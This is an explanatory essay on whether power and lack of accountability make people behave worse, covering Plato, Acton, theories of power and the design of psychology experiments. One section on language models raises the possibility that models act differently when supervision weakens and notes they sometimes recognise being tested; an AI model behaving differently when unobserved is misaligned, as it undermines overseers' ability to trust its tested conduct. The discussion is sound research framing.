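# How Human Behaviour Changes When Power Rises and Accountability Falls, and What This Suggests About AI Agents

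## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers and historians have long asked how people's behaviour changes when they gain power over others, or when nobody can hold them accountable. Psychologists and economists now study this with experiments. The usual suspicion is that people behave worse, but this is hard to test, partly because "power" and "impunity" each cover several different things and the people who hold power are rarely a random sample of humanity. More recently, researchers have begun to ask a related question about AI systems, which learn from human writing and increasingly act on people's behalf.

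### The ring and the letter

The oldest well-known version of the question is the story of Gyges, which Glaucon tells in Plato's *The Republic*, a dialogue of the fourth century BC. Gyges is a shepherd who serves the king of Lydia. After an earthquake, he climbs into a chasm and takes a gold ring from a corpse. He becomes invisible when he turns the ring's setting towards his palm, and reappears when he turns it back. After testing this several times, he arranges to join a party of messengers to the court, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne.

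Glaucon then proposes, in effect, an experiment in which a just man and an unjust man each receive such a ring and are watched to see what they do. He predicts that both will take what they like from the market and kill whom they like, and he concludes that people are just only because it is unsafe for them to be unjust. He makes this argument because he wants to hear Socrates refute it. The encyclopedia article *Plato's Ethics and Politics in The Republic* explains that Socrates takes the challenge to be whether a just life is always better than an unjust one, and that he eventually offers three proofs that it is. Because these proofs concern how one ought to live, they do not settle Glaucon's separate claim about what people would do, which can be tested only by observation.

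The other standard text is Lord Acton's sentence "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely." It comes from a long letter about how to write history, which opens the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*. Acton, a Catholic historian, wrote it to Mandell Creighton on 5 April 1887 to defend his criticisms of Creighton's volumes on the papacy, which he was reviewing. In Acton's view, Creighton had described the later medieval popes as tolerant and enlightened while passing over the Inquisition they ran, and had asked historians to presume that popes and kings did no wrong. Before the famous sentence, Acton replied that any presumption should run against the holders of power and grow as their power grew. He argued that historians had to hold such people responsible because the law had not.

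In context, Acton's remark is a rule for judging historical figures. He supports it with a list of names, including Calvin, Elizabeth I, Cromwell and Louis XIV, but doesn't compare them with people who lacked power. In *The Whig Interpretation of History*, Herbert Butterfield noticed that the thesis could excuse a historical figure as easily as condemn one, because a person corrupted by their office is a little less to blame.

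Plato and Acton describe different situations. Gyges has no authority over anyone when he finds the ring, and his only advantage is that nobody can see him. Acton's popes and kings acted in public and had tribunals and armies at their disposal, but they had no one to judge them. If both kinds of people behave badly, they may do so for different reasons.

### Four changes that usually arrive together

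High office tends to bring more control over other people, a stronger feeling of power, less chance that anyone will trace an act to the person who did it, and less chance of punishment. Because these four often occur together, it is easy to attribute the effects of one to another. They can also occur separately, even in ordinary cases.

A manager who gains the right to set her team's bonuses has more control over others, but she is no harder to identify or punish, because her name is on every decision and her own boss can still dismiss her. She may not feel more powerful, since a new manager can feel overwhelmed. She may also feel more powerful when her formal authority hasn't changed, such as after a good meeting that leaves her feeling she could persuade anyone of anything.

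Now take someone who gives to a food bank anonymously. The gift is final and buys no say over the people who eat the food. Nobody would have punished the donor for giving less, or nothing. All that has changed is that nobody can connect the act with the person, which removes both the praise and the embarrassment. (A thief who cannot be traced escapes punishment as well, so for wrongdoing anonymity and impunity usually travel together, and a careful experiment has to pull them apart.)

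A diplomat with immunity is in nearly the opposite position, because the police know who the diplomat is but the host country's courts cannot try the case. Immunity gives diplomats no authority over local people either. It makes punishment less likely but still possible, because the host government can expel a diplomat and the home government can recall one or waive the immunity. Economists have studied this situation using diplomats' unpaid parking fines.

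Accountability is the expectation of having to justify one's conduct to someone who can reward or punish it. It can fail in at least two ways, as the donor and the diplomat show. Nobody knows whom to ask for a justification of the donor's conduct. The diplomat's hosts know whom to ask, but they can do little about the answer.

Researchers disagree about how to define power. Sturm and Antonakis (2015), in *Interpersonal Power*, define it as the discretion and the means to enforce one's will over others, and they object to definitions that require control over resources. They note that a charismatic leader moves followers who want nothing material from him. Tost (2015), in *When, why, and how do powerholders "feel the power"?*, defends the resource definition with an example. Pat, a respected team member, orders Sandy to do something Sandy would rather not do. If Sandy wants Pat's approval,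 or the team's, Pat controls something Sandy values, and Sandy will probably comply. If Sandy wants neither, Pat is respected but has no power over Sandy. If approval counts as a resource, the two definitions differ little, and "control over outcomes that matter to others" covers most of what both sides want from a definition.

Bettache, Travaglino and Beattie (2025) argue in *Redefining power in social psychology* that power also includes deciding which issues people discuss at all and shaping what they regard as natural, and that brief laboratory tasks with Western students capture little of this. Their objection limits what we can conclude from the experiments about power in general, but it applies less to the narrower question of what happens to a person who suddenly controls someone else's pay.

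The difference between having power and feeling powerful matters more for interpreting the evidence. Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson (2003) proposed the approach-inhibition theory, which holds that power turns people towards rewards and free action. They also observed that people's beliefs about how freely they can use power can conflict with the resources they hold. Tost cites research on people who hold powerful positions but feel powerless. She also cites an experiment she ran with a colleague, in which giving people control affected their behaviour differently from making them feel powerful. But she acknowledges several papers in which the two produced the same results. Findings from an experiment that changes only how powerful people feel may therefore not apply to office-holders, and whether they do has to be checked for each outcome.

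### Change, revelation and selection

When a powerful person behaves badly, power may have changed that person. It may instead have removed an obstacle and revealed what the person was already willing to do. Or people who are willing to behave badly may be the ones who seek power.

Acton's word "corrupt" implies that power changes people, whereas Glaucon argues that it reveals what they are already like, since his just man was never different from the unjust one. The idea of selection is also ancient. Sturm and Antonakis trace to Plato the worry that people who seek power as an end are easily corrupted.

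A small model helps to keep the explanations apart. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), imagine a leader who decides how much to take, $x$, at the expense of a group. With the notation slightly altered, the leader's satisfaction is

$$U(x) = L + g x - c(p)\,\max(x - n,\ 0)$$

Here $L$ is the money the leader starts with, $g$ is the gain from each unit taken, and $n$ is the norm, the most that the group accepts as fair to take. $c(p)$ is the discomfort a leader with power $p$ feels from going one unit past the norm. The leader feels no discomfort taking up to $n$. The leader keeps taking beyond $n$ only if $g$ is larger than $c(p)$.

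Bendahan and colleagues assume that $c$ falls as power rises, which is the change explanation. Under the revelation explanation, $c$ was low from the start, but the person had no chance to take more than $n$ before gaining power. Under the selection explanation, people differ in $c$, and those with low values are the most likely to run for office.

Researchers cannot tell change from selection just by observing office-holders. Suppose one person in five would take a bribe, and half of all officials do. Office might have corrupted many of them, but the same gap would appear if office changed nobody and people willing to take bribes were more likely to apply. Researchers can try to adjust for differences between people who seek office and people who do not, but only for differences someone has measured, and people are reluctant to report that they would take a bribe.

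Random assignment solves this problem. If a coin toss decides which volunteers get power, about one in five people in each group will be prone to bribery, and every other trait will be roughly balanced too, including traits nobody thought to measure. If a difference then appears between the groups, beyond what chance would produce, the power must have caused it. Outside the laboratory, the nearest substitute is a natural experiment, in which a real event changes conditions for some people almost at random. Random assignment only shows what power does to the volunteers, though, many of whom would never have sought it, and people who do seek power may respond differently.

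Assigning power by coin toss is much less help in telling whether power changes people or reveals what they were already like, because the people given power keep their existing dispositions. Bendahan and colleagues got somewhat further with two experiments, which had 478 and 240 participants. They appointed leaders and let them divide real money, with payoffs set so that every 5 units a leader gained cost the followers 6. Leaders with more followers took more at the group's expense, and so did leaders with more options to choose from. The second finding is ambiguous, because more options also give an unchanged person more room to be selfish. In the second experiment, the researchers also measured honesty as a personality trait. Honesty predicted how antisocial the leaders' decisions were at the start, but it did not protect honest leaders from the effect of power, so power had an effect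 beyond existing disposition.

The two explanations may not be fully separable. In a review of the psychology of power, Guinote (2017) treats power as something that makes people pursue their goals harder. On that account, they may have had those goals before they gained power.

### Reading the numbers

Arguments about these experiments often depend on four statistical ideas, and one example will illustrate them all. In *The Source of Power Matters*, researchers asked men in a military context to imagine a woman who ranked either below or above them, and to rate how powerful they felt on a scale from 1 to 7. The 118 men who imagined a lower-ranking woman averaged 2.9, and the 114 who imagined a higher-ranking one averaged 2.2.

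An effect size measures such a difference against the ordinary spread of answers. The typical spread within these groups was about 1.6 points, so a gap of 0.7 is a little under half of it. The paper's own figure, calculated from unrounded data, is *d* = 0.47, where *d* is psychologists' symbol for this effect size. If scores follow a bell curve, a man picked at random from the higher-scoring group would report more felt power than one from the other group about 63 times in 100, so the groups overlap a great deal. The men's general sense of power, as opposed to the momentary feeling, hardly differed between the groups (5.4 against 5.5).

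Statistical power, which is unrelated to power over people, is the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists. Detecting an effect usually means finding a difference so large that chance alone would produce one like it less than one time in twenty. If the true effect is 0.47, a study as large as this one would detect it about 95 times in 100, while a study with 20 people in each group would detect it about 30 times in 100.

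A null result from a small study is weak evidence that there is no effect. A pretest for *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* gave about 70 people a scrambled-sentence task meant to make some of them feel powerful. The "powerful" group scored no higher on feeling powerful, averaging 4.46 against 4.57 for the other group. But with about 35 people in each group, the pretest would miss a true effect of 0.47 standard deviations about half the time.

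The paper mentions that pretest only in a parenthesis, and many like it are never reported. Publication bias is the tendency of journals to print, and researchers to submit, mainly the studies that found something. With 20 people per group, only an observed effect of about 0.64 or more counts as a detection. If only detections are published, every published study will overstate a true effect of 0.47, and a reader who averages those studies will be confident in an estimate that is too high.

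The remedy is a direct replication, in which a new team repeats the original procedure as closely as possible, preferably with far more people and a commitment to publish whatever the result. A large replication that finds no effect can rule out an effect of the size the first study reported, though it does not prove that the effect is zero.

### Why the question reaches language models

A language model is first trained to predict text. It receives passages from a very large body of mostly human writing and, at each point, assigns a probability to every word or word-fragment that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, to make the actual next one slightly more probable. After many repetitions, the model can continue almost any kind of text. Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers train it further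 on examples of good answers, then reward outputs that people, other models or automatic checks rate highly. If they also reward it for completing tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, it becomes an agent, which takes actions as well as producing text.

Human writing is full of tyrants, embezzlers and people who thought nobody was looking, so a model that predicts it well has to learn something about how people behave with power and without supervision. It is an open question whether any of this survives post-training as a tendency in the model's own actions. The question matters in practice because developers test these systems under supervision and customers may later use them with less. Supervision can also weaken without anyone deciding to relax it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes settings in which several agents work together and every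 action is logged, but no single log contains the whole chain of reasoning and a human reviewer struggles to reconstruct it. Findings about people need care when applied to models. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) contrasts a person who knows that someone is watching with a model whose instructions never mention an observer, present or absent. It goes too far in concluding that such a model has no representation of an observer at all, because the model may infer one from the rest of its input, and models sometimes recognise that they are probably being tested.

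## Theories of why power changes behaviour

Much of the recent psychology of power starts from *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson, 2003), which drew together scattered findings about powerful and powerless people and proposed a single explanation for them, the approach-inhibition theory. Other psychologists have since offered different explanations, which lead to different predictions. In two simpler explanations, deterrence and self-image, the situation changes and the person stays the same.

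### Approach-inhibition theory

Keltner and colleagues define power as a person's relative capacity to change other people's states by providing or withholding resources, or by punishing them. According to Psych Safety's *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*, a summary of the paper for practitioners, they distinguish power from status, authority and dominance. Status is the respect other people grant, authority comes with a role in an institution, and dominance is behaviour aimed at getting power. A newcomer, for example, can behave dominantly for years without gaining power.

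The mechanism comes from the psychologist Jeffrey Gray, who proposed that people have separate motivational systems for opportunities and threats. The behavioural approach system responds to signs of reward and moves a person towards the reward. The behavioural inhibition system responds to threats. It interrupts what the person is doing, makes them watchful and causes unpleasant feelings.

Keltner and colleagues argue that power affects which of these systems is more active. Powerful people have more resources, and fewer people can interfere with them, so they meet more rewards and fewer threats. This activates the approach system. They should then feel better, notice rewards more, judge people and situations quickly and automatically, and act with less restraint. People with little power depend on others who can punish or obstruct them, which activates the inhibition system. They should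 feel worse, watch for threats, think more carefully and hold back. In a meeting, for example, a director with a half-formed idea notices the chance of approval and starts talking, while a trainee with the same idea notices a colleague's raised eyebrow and keeps quiet.

The theory consists of twelve propositions. Ten of them form pairs:

| | As power rises | As power falls |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | More positive emotion | More negative emotion |
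| Attention | More sensitivity to rewards | More sensitivity to threats and punishment |
| View of people | Seeing others as means to one's own ends | Seeing oneself as a means to others' ends |
| Thinking | More automatic | More controlled |
| Action | More approach | More inhibition |

The other two concern only the powerful, and predict that their behaviour will become more consistent and more often socially inappropriate. Psych Safety counts twenty-nine hypotheses under these propositions. Some concern everyday behaviour, predicting that powerful people will take second helpings more readily, eat more messily, and tease and interrupt more.

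Some of the supporting evidence has other explanations. In one study of US Supreme Court opinions, justices writing for a minority used more complex reasoning than justices writing for a unanimous court. This fits the idea that low power makes people think harder. But dissenting justices, unlike those writing for a unanimous court, have an opposing argument to answer, which could explain the difference.

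Few of the theory's propositions are directly about morality. The closest are those about treating others as means and behaving inappropriately. The theory gives a reason to expect bolder conduct, but whether that conduct is worse depends on which impulses the person had been holding back. Someone who acts with less restraint might also be quicker to help a stranger.

Keltner and colleagues also named conditions that should change the effect of power. One is the stability of the hierarchy, since a powerful person who might lose their position faces a threat. Another is accountability, which brings back some of the prospect of punishment that power removed. For example, a mayor who has to defend every contract before an auditor should be more restrained than one who controls the same budget and answers to nobody. Individual and cultural differences, such as how much a person values dominance,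 should matter too.

However, the theory makes it hard to separate power from low accountability, because it treats freedom from interference as part of how power works. *From power to action* (Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee, 2003) defines power as the ability to control resources "without social interference". Under that definition, an experiment on power cannot show whether control or impunity caused a change in behaviour.

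*The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power* (Wei and Jiao, 2025) pooled 261 results from 154 papers and separated the power people held from the power they felt. Holding power made people feel more powerful, and that feeling was associated with more approach and less inhibition, as the theory predicts. But holding power also had a direct effect, which was to increase inhibition. A plausible reason is that real positions bring duties and scrutiny, while a passing feeling of power does not. If that is right, experiments that change only the feeling will overstate how uninhibited people in positions of power become.

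### Power as freedom to pursue any goal

Guinote (2017), in *How Power Affects People*, also explains power's effects through the approach system, but disagrees about what that system makes people do. In her account, powerful people usually work harder at goals that come with their role or disposition, which tend to take priority over food, sex and other pleasures. She also expects powerful people to regulate themselves better, because they concentrate on what matters to them and ignore the rest.

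Suppose a supplier offers a hospital director a lavish lunch in the middle of a budget crisis. If power makes people more responsive to rewards, the director should find the lunch harder to resist. If power makes people pursue their main goals harder, the director should skip the lunch and work on the budget, unless the director took the job mainly for such perks.

The two accounts also disagree about how consistently powerful people behave. Keltner and colleagues expect power to make a person's behaviour more consistent, because the person no longer has to adjust to others. In her earlier situated focus theory, Guinote argued that powerful people respond more strongly to whatever goal the present situation makes prominent. They would then be single-minded in each setting but might behave quite differently from one setting to another. For example, a manager might be ruthless in a negotiation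 and indulgent at a staff party.

*Relationship orientation as a moderator of the effects of social power* (Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh, 2001) tested whether power serves good goals as well as bad ones. It compared people with a communal orientation, who attend to others' needs, with people with an exchange orientation, who expect a return for what they give. In three studies, the researchers brought power to mind without participants noticing, using words in one study and cues in the surroundings in the other two. Communal participants then behaved more responsibly towards others, while exchange-oriented participants acted more in their own interest. A theory that power simply corrupts cannot explain the communal participants' behaviour. However, the researchers only brought the idea of power to mind and gave nobody control over anyone else.

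Opposite effects of this kind would cancel out in an average. If half the participants give £1 more after feeling powerful and the other half give £1 less, the average change is zero although everyone has changed. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) found no significant overall effect of temporarily induced feelings of power on helpful behaviour, across 106 results and 14,871 people. This is compatible with the goal-pursuit account, but it could also mean that the brief tasks used to induce these feelings did very little. The effect varied, however, with how visible the behaviour was to others, which suggests that concern about observers plays some part.

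### Distance from other people

Magee and Smith (2013) argue in *The social distance theory of power* that unequal dependence leads to unequal feelings of distance. If Ana needs Ben more than Ben needs Ana, Ben has less reason to work out what Ana thinks or feels, so he feels further from her than she does from him. They argue that this distance in turn makes people think more abstractly. A director planning redundancies may think of a headcount target, while a team leader may think of the colleague who has just bought a house.

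On this account, a powerful person can do harm without being tempted by anything. The director above need not feel a rush of positive emotion and may gain nothing from the redundancies, but is no longer moved by other people's feelings. If distance is the cause, bringing the director closer to the staff should reduce the effect even if the director's authority stays the same. Approach-inhibition theory gives no particular reason to expect this, unless closeness also changes the rewards or threats the director faces.

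Abstract thinking might also improve conduct in some cases, since a person who thinks in general terms may keep their principles in mind when facing a small temptation. Magee and Smith accordingly say that distance can affect self-control and how closely people's behaviour matches their values. They also criticise approach-inhibition theory, saying that it is limited in what it can predict and that there is little direct evidence for its proposed mechanisms. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a large meta-analysis, later tried to provide that evidence.

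### Whose power matters

The theories so far treat power as one quantity that a person has more or less of. Maner and colleagues (2022), in *Actor and Partner Power Are Distinct and Have Differential Effects*, distinguish two kinds of power in any relationship. Actor power is how much a person can influence their partner, and partner power is how much the partner can influence them. More of one need not mean less of the other. In a close marriage, each spouse may have a great deal of influence over the other, and in a failing one, neither may have any.

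Laboratory experiments often change both how much influence people have and how much others control them. When researchers assign one participant to be the boss and another the subordinate, the subordinate loses influence and also comes under the boss's control. If the subordinate then behaves timidly, either change could be responsible.

Overall and colleagues measured people's influence over their partners separately from their partners' influence over them. They ran six studies with 1,787 people, mostly couples, in daily life and in conversations recorded in the laboratory. People with less influence over their partners suppressed their emotions more. People whose partners had more influence over them put the partner's needs first more often. The team found the same pattern when they asked employees about their managers. In close relationships, people also hid their feelings more from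 partners who had little power, perhaps to protect them, a result the researchers had not expected.

These are associations, and some of the causation could run backwards, because someone who never expresses disagreement may lose influence. Still, the distinction can be tested. Suppose an employee gets a contract that prevents the manager from dismissing them, but gains no influence over the manager. Approach-inhibition theory implies that the employee will speak more freely, because they have less to fear. If Overall and colleagues are right, the employee should mainly become less attentive to the manager's needs and remain about as guarded as before.

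### Evolutionary accounts

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Why Does Power Corrupt?* (2008) offers an evolutionary explanation for why power corrupts people. Ancestors who used power to get more mates and more food for their children would have left more descendants. But nobody gains followers by announcing such plans, and people are imperfect liars. Evolution could therefore have favoured people who sincerely believed that the present rulers were corrupt and that they themselves would rule better, but who enjoyed power once they had it.

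Under this account, even sincere good intentions before taking office are a poor guide to conduct afterwards. Bendahan and colleagues found that honesty did not protect leaders from the effect of power, which fits this theory but also several others. Yudkowsky allows that readers may call his argument a just-so story. He also raises the important objection that hunter-gatherer bands tend to be fairly egalitarian, so few of our ancestors may have had much power to exploit. A general tendency to test limits and repeat whatever works could produce much of the same behaviour without any special response to power. Yudkowsky thinks people can resist the temptation, so the theory does not make corruption inevitable. Because it depends on human ancestry, the theory could apply to language models only indirectly, through what they learn from human writing.

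Evolutionary reasoning can also lead to the opposite expectation. *A Reciprocal Influence Model of Social Power* (Keltner, Van Kleef and colleagues, 2008) argues that a strong individual cannot easily dominate several weaker ones who form an alliance. Power should therefore go to people who advance the group's interests, and gossip and reputation should then keep them in check. Abuse would become more likely when subordinates cannot talk to each other or damage the leader's reputation.

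The evidence offered about who gains power comes from research on a fraternity, a sorority and a mixed student residence. In the fraternity and the sorority, people who rated themselves as more extraverted gained more standing with their peers. This only weakly supports the idea that groups reward service, because extraversion includes assertiveness as well as sociability, and the students may have deferred to whoever spoke up most.

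### Deterrence and self-image

All the explanations above involve something happening to the powerful person's feelings, thoughts or motives. Deterrence needs none of this. Economists since Gary Becker in the 1960s have modelled wrongdoing as a choice in which people compare what they would gain with the penalty they expect. Self-image adds a private cost, since most people want to think of themselves as decent. A simple version of the combined choice is that a person does wrong when

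$$b > q s + m$$

where $b$ is the benefit, $q$ is the chance of punishment, $s$ is the size of the penalty and $m$ is the cost to the person's self-image, all except $q$ measured in money.

Suppose an official could gain £100 by falsifying an expense claim and would be fined £300 if caught. We assume for now that the official's self-image is not at stake, so $m$ is zero. If the chance of being caught is one in two, the expected penalty is £150 and the official stays honest. If it falls to one in five, the expected penalty is £60 and the official cheats. The official's desires and character are the same in both cases, which is close to Glaucon's view of the just man with the ring.

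Deterrence theory therefore predicts different effects from control and impunity. Giving the official authority over more staff should not affect this decision unless it changes the benefit or the expected penalty, while removing the auditor should affect it even if the official gains no authority. Conduct should also improve as soon as people believe that enforcement has returned, but if power had changed them, the improvement might take longer.

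Now suppose that cheating would also cost the official £50 worth of self-respect. With a one-in-five chance of being caught, the total cost is £110, and the official stays honest. But if a colleague remarks that everyone rounds up their expenses, the loss of self-respect might fall to £10. The total is then £70 and the official cheats, although the risk of punishment has not changed. The remark gives the official what economists call moral wiggle room, a feature of a situation that lets people act selfishly without seeing themselves, or being seen, as selfish.

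Anonymity need not remove all restraint, because people still know what they did and want to think of themselves as decent. Power can weaken this restraint by giving people excuses that others lack. A chief executive who takes a large bonus can call it the market rate, and a minister who hides an embarrassing report can say that publishing it would cause panic. They may therefore behave worse even though they care about decency as much as before.

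In practice several of these explanations can be true at once. Power might strengthen a person's goals, raise $b$ by offering larger prizes, lower $q$ by putting the person in charge of the auditors, and lower $m$ by supplying excuses. Telling them apart requires situations where their predictions differ:

| Theory | Mechanism | Distinguishing prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Approach-inhibition | Rewards and freedom activate approach, and threats activate inhibition | Power makes people seek rewards and act with less restraint, and accountability weakens the effect |
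| Goal pursuit | Power strengthens a person's existing goals or those the situation makes prominent | Caring people become more helpful, and self-interested people more selfish |
| Social distance | Needing others less makes them feel remote | Closer contact reduces the effect even if control stays the same |
| Actor and partner power | Own influence affects self-restraint, and the partner's influence affects attention to the partner's needs | Freeing people from a boss's control makes them less attentive to the boss, but no less guarded |
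| Evolved exploitation | Gaining power triggers an inherited tendency to exploit it | Sincere good intentions beforehand do not predict good conduct afterwards |
| Reciprocal influence | Groups grant power and limit it through alliances and gossip | Abuse rises when subordinates cannot communicate |
| Deterrence | People compare benefits with expected penalties | Control has no effect if benefits and expected penalties stay the same |
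| Self-image | People avoid acts that would make them think badly of themselves | A good excuse worsens conduct even if the risk of punishment stays the same |

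## How experiments give people power

Researchers test theories of power by making some people more powerful than others, usually for an hour or less. They can ask participants to remember having power, give them a role such as manager, or let them decide what happens to another participant's money or evaluation. Some studies instead use a questionnaire to measure how powerful people already feel. These methods change or measure different things, so a finding from one may not hold for another.

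### Remembering power

The standard recall task comes from Galinsky and colleagues. Participants in the high-power group write about an incident in which they had power over someone, and those in the low-power group write about one in which someone had power over them. The instructions define power as controlling whether another person gets something they want, or being in a position to evaluate them. The task is cheap and takes a few minutes, which helps explain why it became so common.

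In one experiment, 66 undergraduates did this and then went into separate rooms. To reinforce the memory, the high-power group divided lottery tickets between themselves and another participant, while the low-power group guessed how someone in the high-power group would divide them. In each room, a fan blew straight at the participant's chair. Nobody had told participants whether they could touch it, and a discreetly placed camera recorded what they did. In the high-power group, 18 of 26 people (69%) moved the fan, turned it off or unplugged it, compared with 14 of 33 (42%) in the low-power group.

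A gap of 27 percentage points is large, but it depends on very few people. If one more person in the high-power group had put up with the fan, the difference would not have been statistically significant at the usual threshold. Moving a fan also hurts nobody, so the result is evidence that remembering having power makes people bolder, but not that it makes them behave worse.

It is also unclear whether the task made anyone feel powerful. As a manipulation check, an assistant rated on a 7-point scale how much power the essays described. The high-power essays averaged 5.85 and the low-power essays 2.33. But Sturm and Antonakis point out that a check like this only shows that participants wrote the essay they were asked to write.

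Sturm and Antonakis are more worried about demand effects. Suppose one participant has just written about being in charge, another has written about what he did yesterday, and both must decide how selfish to be. The first can guess that the study is about power and, having just described herself as the boss, may act as she thinks bosses act. The second has no such prompt. If she is more selfish than he is, we can't tell whether that is because she felt powerful or because she was playing the part. Asking participants whether they feel powerful doesn't solve the problem. If the question comes before the decision, it gives away the purpose of the study, and if it comes afterwards, participants may give the answer they think the researchers want.

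This objection is weaker for the fan than for a decision about sharing money, because a fan has no obvious connection with power. None of the participants had linked the fan to the essay when the researchers questioned them afterwards. But people can follow a script without suspecting what the experiment is testing, and Galinsky and colleagues accepted that their participants might have been thinking about how a powerful person should behave.

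The task also requires a suitable memory, which a student who has never been in charge of anything may struggle to find. Columbia Business School's *The ability to act powerful rests on the ease with which individuals retrieve memories of feeling powerful* describes research linking the effect to how easily people recall the memory. Another simple method is "power posing", in which people adopt an expansive posture, but later studies have cast doubt on many of its claimed effects.

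Researchers can also induce feelings of power outside the laboratory. Foulk describes a study of 108 managers and leaders over ten working days. On half of the days, they did a task designed to make them feel powerful, and on the others they did a neutral one. Foulk considers the results largely in line with Acton's prediction. Stable differences in character could not explain them, because the study compared each person's behaviour across the two kinds of day. However, the participants had the same authority throughout, so the study tested only the effect of feeling powerful.

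### Becoming the manager

Assigning roles is an older method. The classic example is David Kipnis's *Does Power Corrupt?* (1972). *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) summarises its procedure. Kipnis asked 28 business students to supervise workers in a simulated business. Half the students could transfer workers and raise or cut their pay, while the rest could only try to persuade them.

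The supervisors with these powers relied on persuasion alone in 16% of their 198 attempts to influence their workers. The other supervisors did so in 100% of their attempts, but this contrast shows little because persuasion was all they had.

Kipnis also found that supervisors with powers rated their workers lower, and the more often they tried to influence a worker, the less they valued that worker. Supervisors without powers were almost three times as likely to attribute workers' effort to the workers' own motivation, while those with powers tended to credit outside causes such as pay. Only 35% of the supervisors with powers wanted to meet the worker for a coffee or a Coke, compared with 79% of the others (about 5 of 14 and 11 of 14). Chance alone would produce a gap this large roughly one time in twenty.

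These results suggest how control over pay might lead to contempt. A supervisor who gets more work out of someone by offering raises can easily conclude that the worker only cares about money. That conclusion isn't necessarily a moral failing, because the raise is a sensible explanation when output goes up right after the supervisor offers it.

MacLellan tried to repeat the experiment by email with seven students, who supervised invented workers solving Sudoku puzzles. He reports that the students used their powers in only 2 of 28 attempts, and suggests that managers now find blatant uses of power less acceptable. But he seems to have counted only threats of punishment. All four participants who had powers offered their workers a two-dollar raise, which is also a use of power. The study is far too small to tell us much about changing norms, but it illustrates a weakness of this method. Three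 of the seven students openly questioned whether the workers existed, and people who doubt that their subordinates are real may not believe they have any power.

Roles also come with expectations about how to behave. The Stanford prison study, which assigned students to be guards or prisoners, is an extreme case, but the expectations needn't be harsh. In Overbeck and Park (2001), participants playing professors and students exchanged emails about a meeting. The "professors" later remembered more of the details, although several theories predict that powerful people pay less attention to others. One explanation is that people expect professors to take responsibility for their students. A difference found in a role experiment may therefore be due to power or to participants playing the part.

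### Controlling pay and evaluations

Anderson and Berdahl (2002), in *The Experience of Power*, used a procedure that combines a role with control over real rewards. Galinsky and colleagues adapted it for an experiment with 32 students and university staff. Participants filled in a "leadership questionnaire", which the experimenter took away and pretended to mark. She then announced who was best suited to be the manager, although the researchers had chosen at random. The manager would direct the others in building a Lego model, evaluate them privately, and decide how to divide a $15 bonus. The builders could not evaluate the manager.

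Before any building began, everyone played one hand of simulated blackjack, supposedly for a different study. They held 16 points against a dealer showing a 10, and chose whether to take another card. Taking one slightly improves the odds, but many players don't, perhaps because going over 21 feels worse than losing to the dealer. Twelve of the 13 managers took the card (92%), compared with 11 of the 19 builders (58%).

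This gives participants actual power rather than a memory of it, but it may also affect them in other ways. The experimenter had just told the managers that they were the best leaders in the room, which might have made them confident even without any power. Managers also had a task to plan, so they may have paid less attention to the cards, and they may have felt that managers ought to be decisive. Galinsky and colleagues acknowledge the last two possibilities, and turned to the recall task partly to avoid them. They also note that managers controlled their own share of the bonus as well as other people's. This matters because *Power corrupts, but control doesn't* argues that antisocial tendencies come from power over others, not from control over one's own life.

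The session then ended before anyone built the model. The managers had expected to control other people's money but never had to divide the bonus, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have divided it fairly.

### Power or powerlessness?

Suppose 60 of 100 people in a high-power group interrupt a speaker, and 40 of 100 in a low-power group do. Without a third group given neither high nor low power, we can't tell whether power made people ruder or powerlessness made them more polite.

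Most studies lack that group. Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018), in *Low power individuals in social power research*, reviewed 399 studies from 153 articles:

| Groups compared | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High power and low power only | 257 | 64.4% |
| One power group and a control group | 74 | 18.6% |
| High power, low power and a control group | 68 | 17.0% |

Of the 74 studies that compared a single power group with a control group, 71 used a high-power group and only 3 used a low-power group. Schaerer and colleagues also found that researchers attributed their results to high power in 52.5% of studies without a control group and to low power in 6.2%, although the design supported neither conclusion.

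The fan experiment has this problem. The blackjack experiment is better because Galinsky and colleagues later tested 17 people who had no role. Of these, 59% took the card, almost the same as the builders. This suggests that being a manager made people bolder and being a builder had little effect. But the researchers tested these people separately instead of randomly assigning everyone to the three groups, and with only 17 people they could easily have missed a modest effect of being a builder.

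In two experiments, Schaerer and colleagues found that people with low power took less action, while people with high power took more. Yet both groups objectified others, or treated them as tools, to the same extent. The researchers suggest that any unequal relationship encourages people on both sides to think about what they can get out of each other. A study that compared only the powerful with the powerless would have found no difference in objectification, and could have missed that both differ from equals. The usual control task, writing about what one did yesterday, may not be enough either, since it doesn't put people in an equal relationship.

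### Measuring felt power by questionnaire

Questionnaires such as the Sense of Power Scale (Anderson, John and Keltner, 2012) ask people to rate their own power in their relationships. Researchers can use them to study people they could hardly assign to positions at random, such as executives and married couples. DeCelles and colleagues (2012), for example, surveyed working adults and ran a laboratory experiment with students. People who felt powerful were more self-interested if being moral mattered little to how they saw themselves, and less self-interested if it mattered a lot.

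Sturm and Antonakis list several problems with such scales. People may exaggerate or play down their power, depending on what their culture admires. If the same person rates both their power and their conduct, a habit of giving high or low ratings can make the two seem related when they aren't. The scale may also partly measure personality, since a confident extravert will probably report more power than a shy colleague in the same job. Even an accurate scale can't separate the effects of power from the effects of traits common among people who obtain it.

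### When power makes people more generous

An experiment can only show that power makes people kinder if it gives them a chance to be kind. Galinsky and colleagues included such a chance in an experiment with 155 business students. Some recalled having power, some recalled being under someone else's power, and a control group described the previous day. Each student then played one of two games involving a shared pool of points. In one, students could take up to 10 points per round from the pool. In the other, they received 10 points per round and could return as many as they liked. More points meant a better chance of winning a gift certificate, but if the pool failed, nobody could win.

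In the giving game, the high-power group returned an average of 5.38 points per round, against 4.14 in the control group and 3.84 in the low-power group. The gap between the first two was a little over half a standard deviation. The high-power group also took the most in the taking game (7.20 points, against 6.70 and 6.33), but that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

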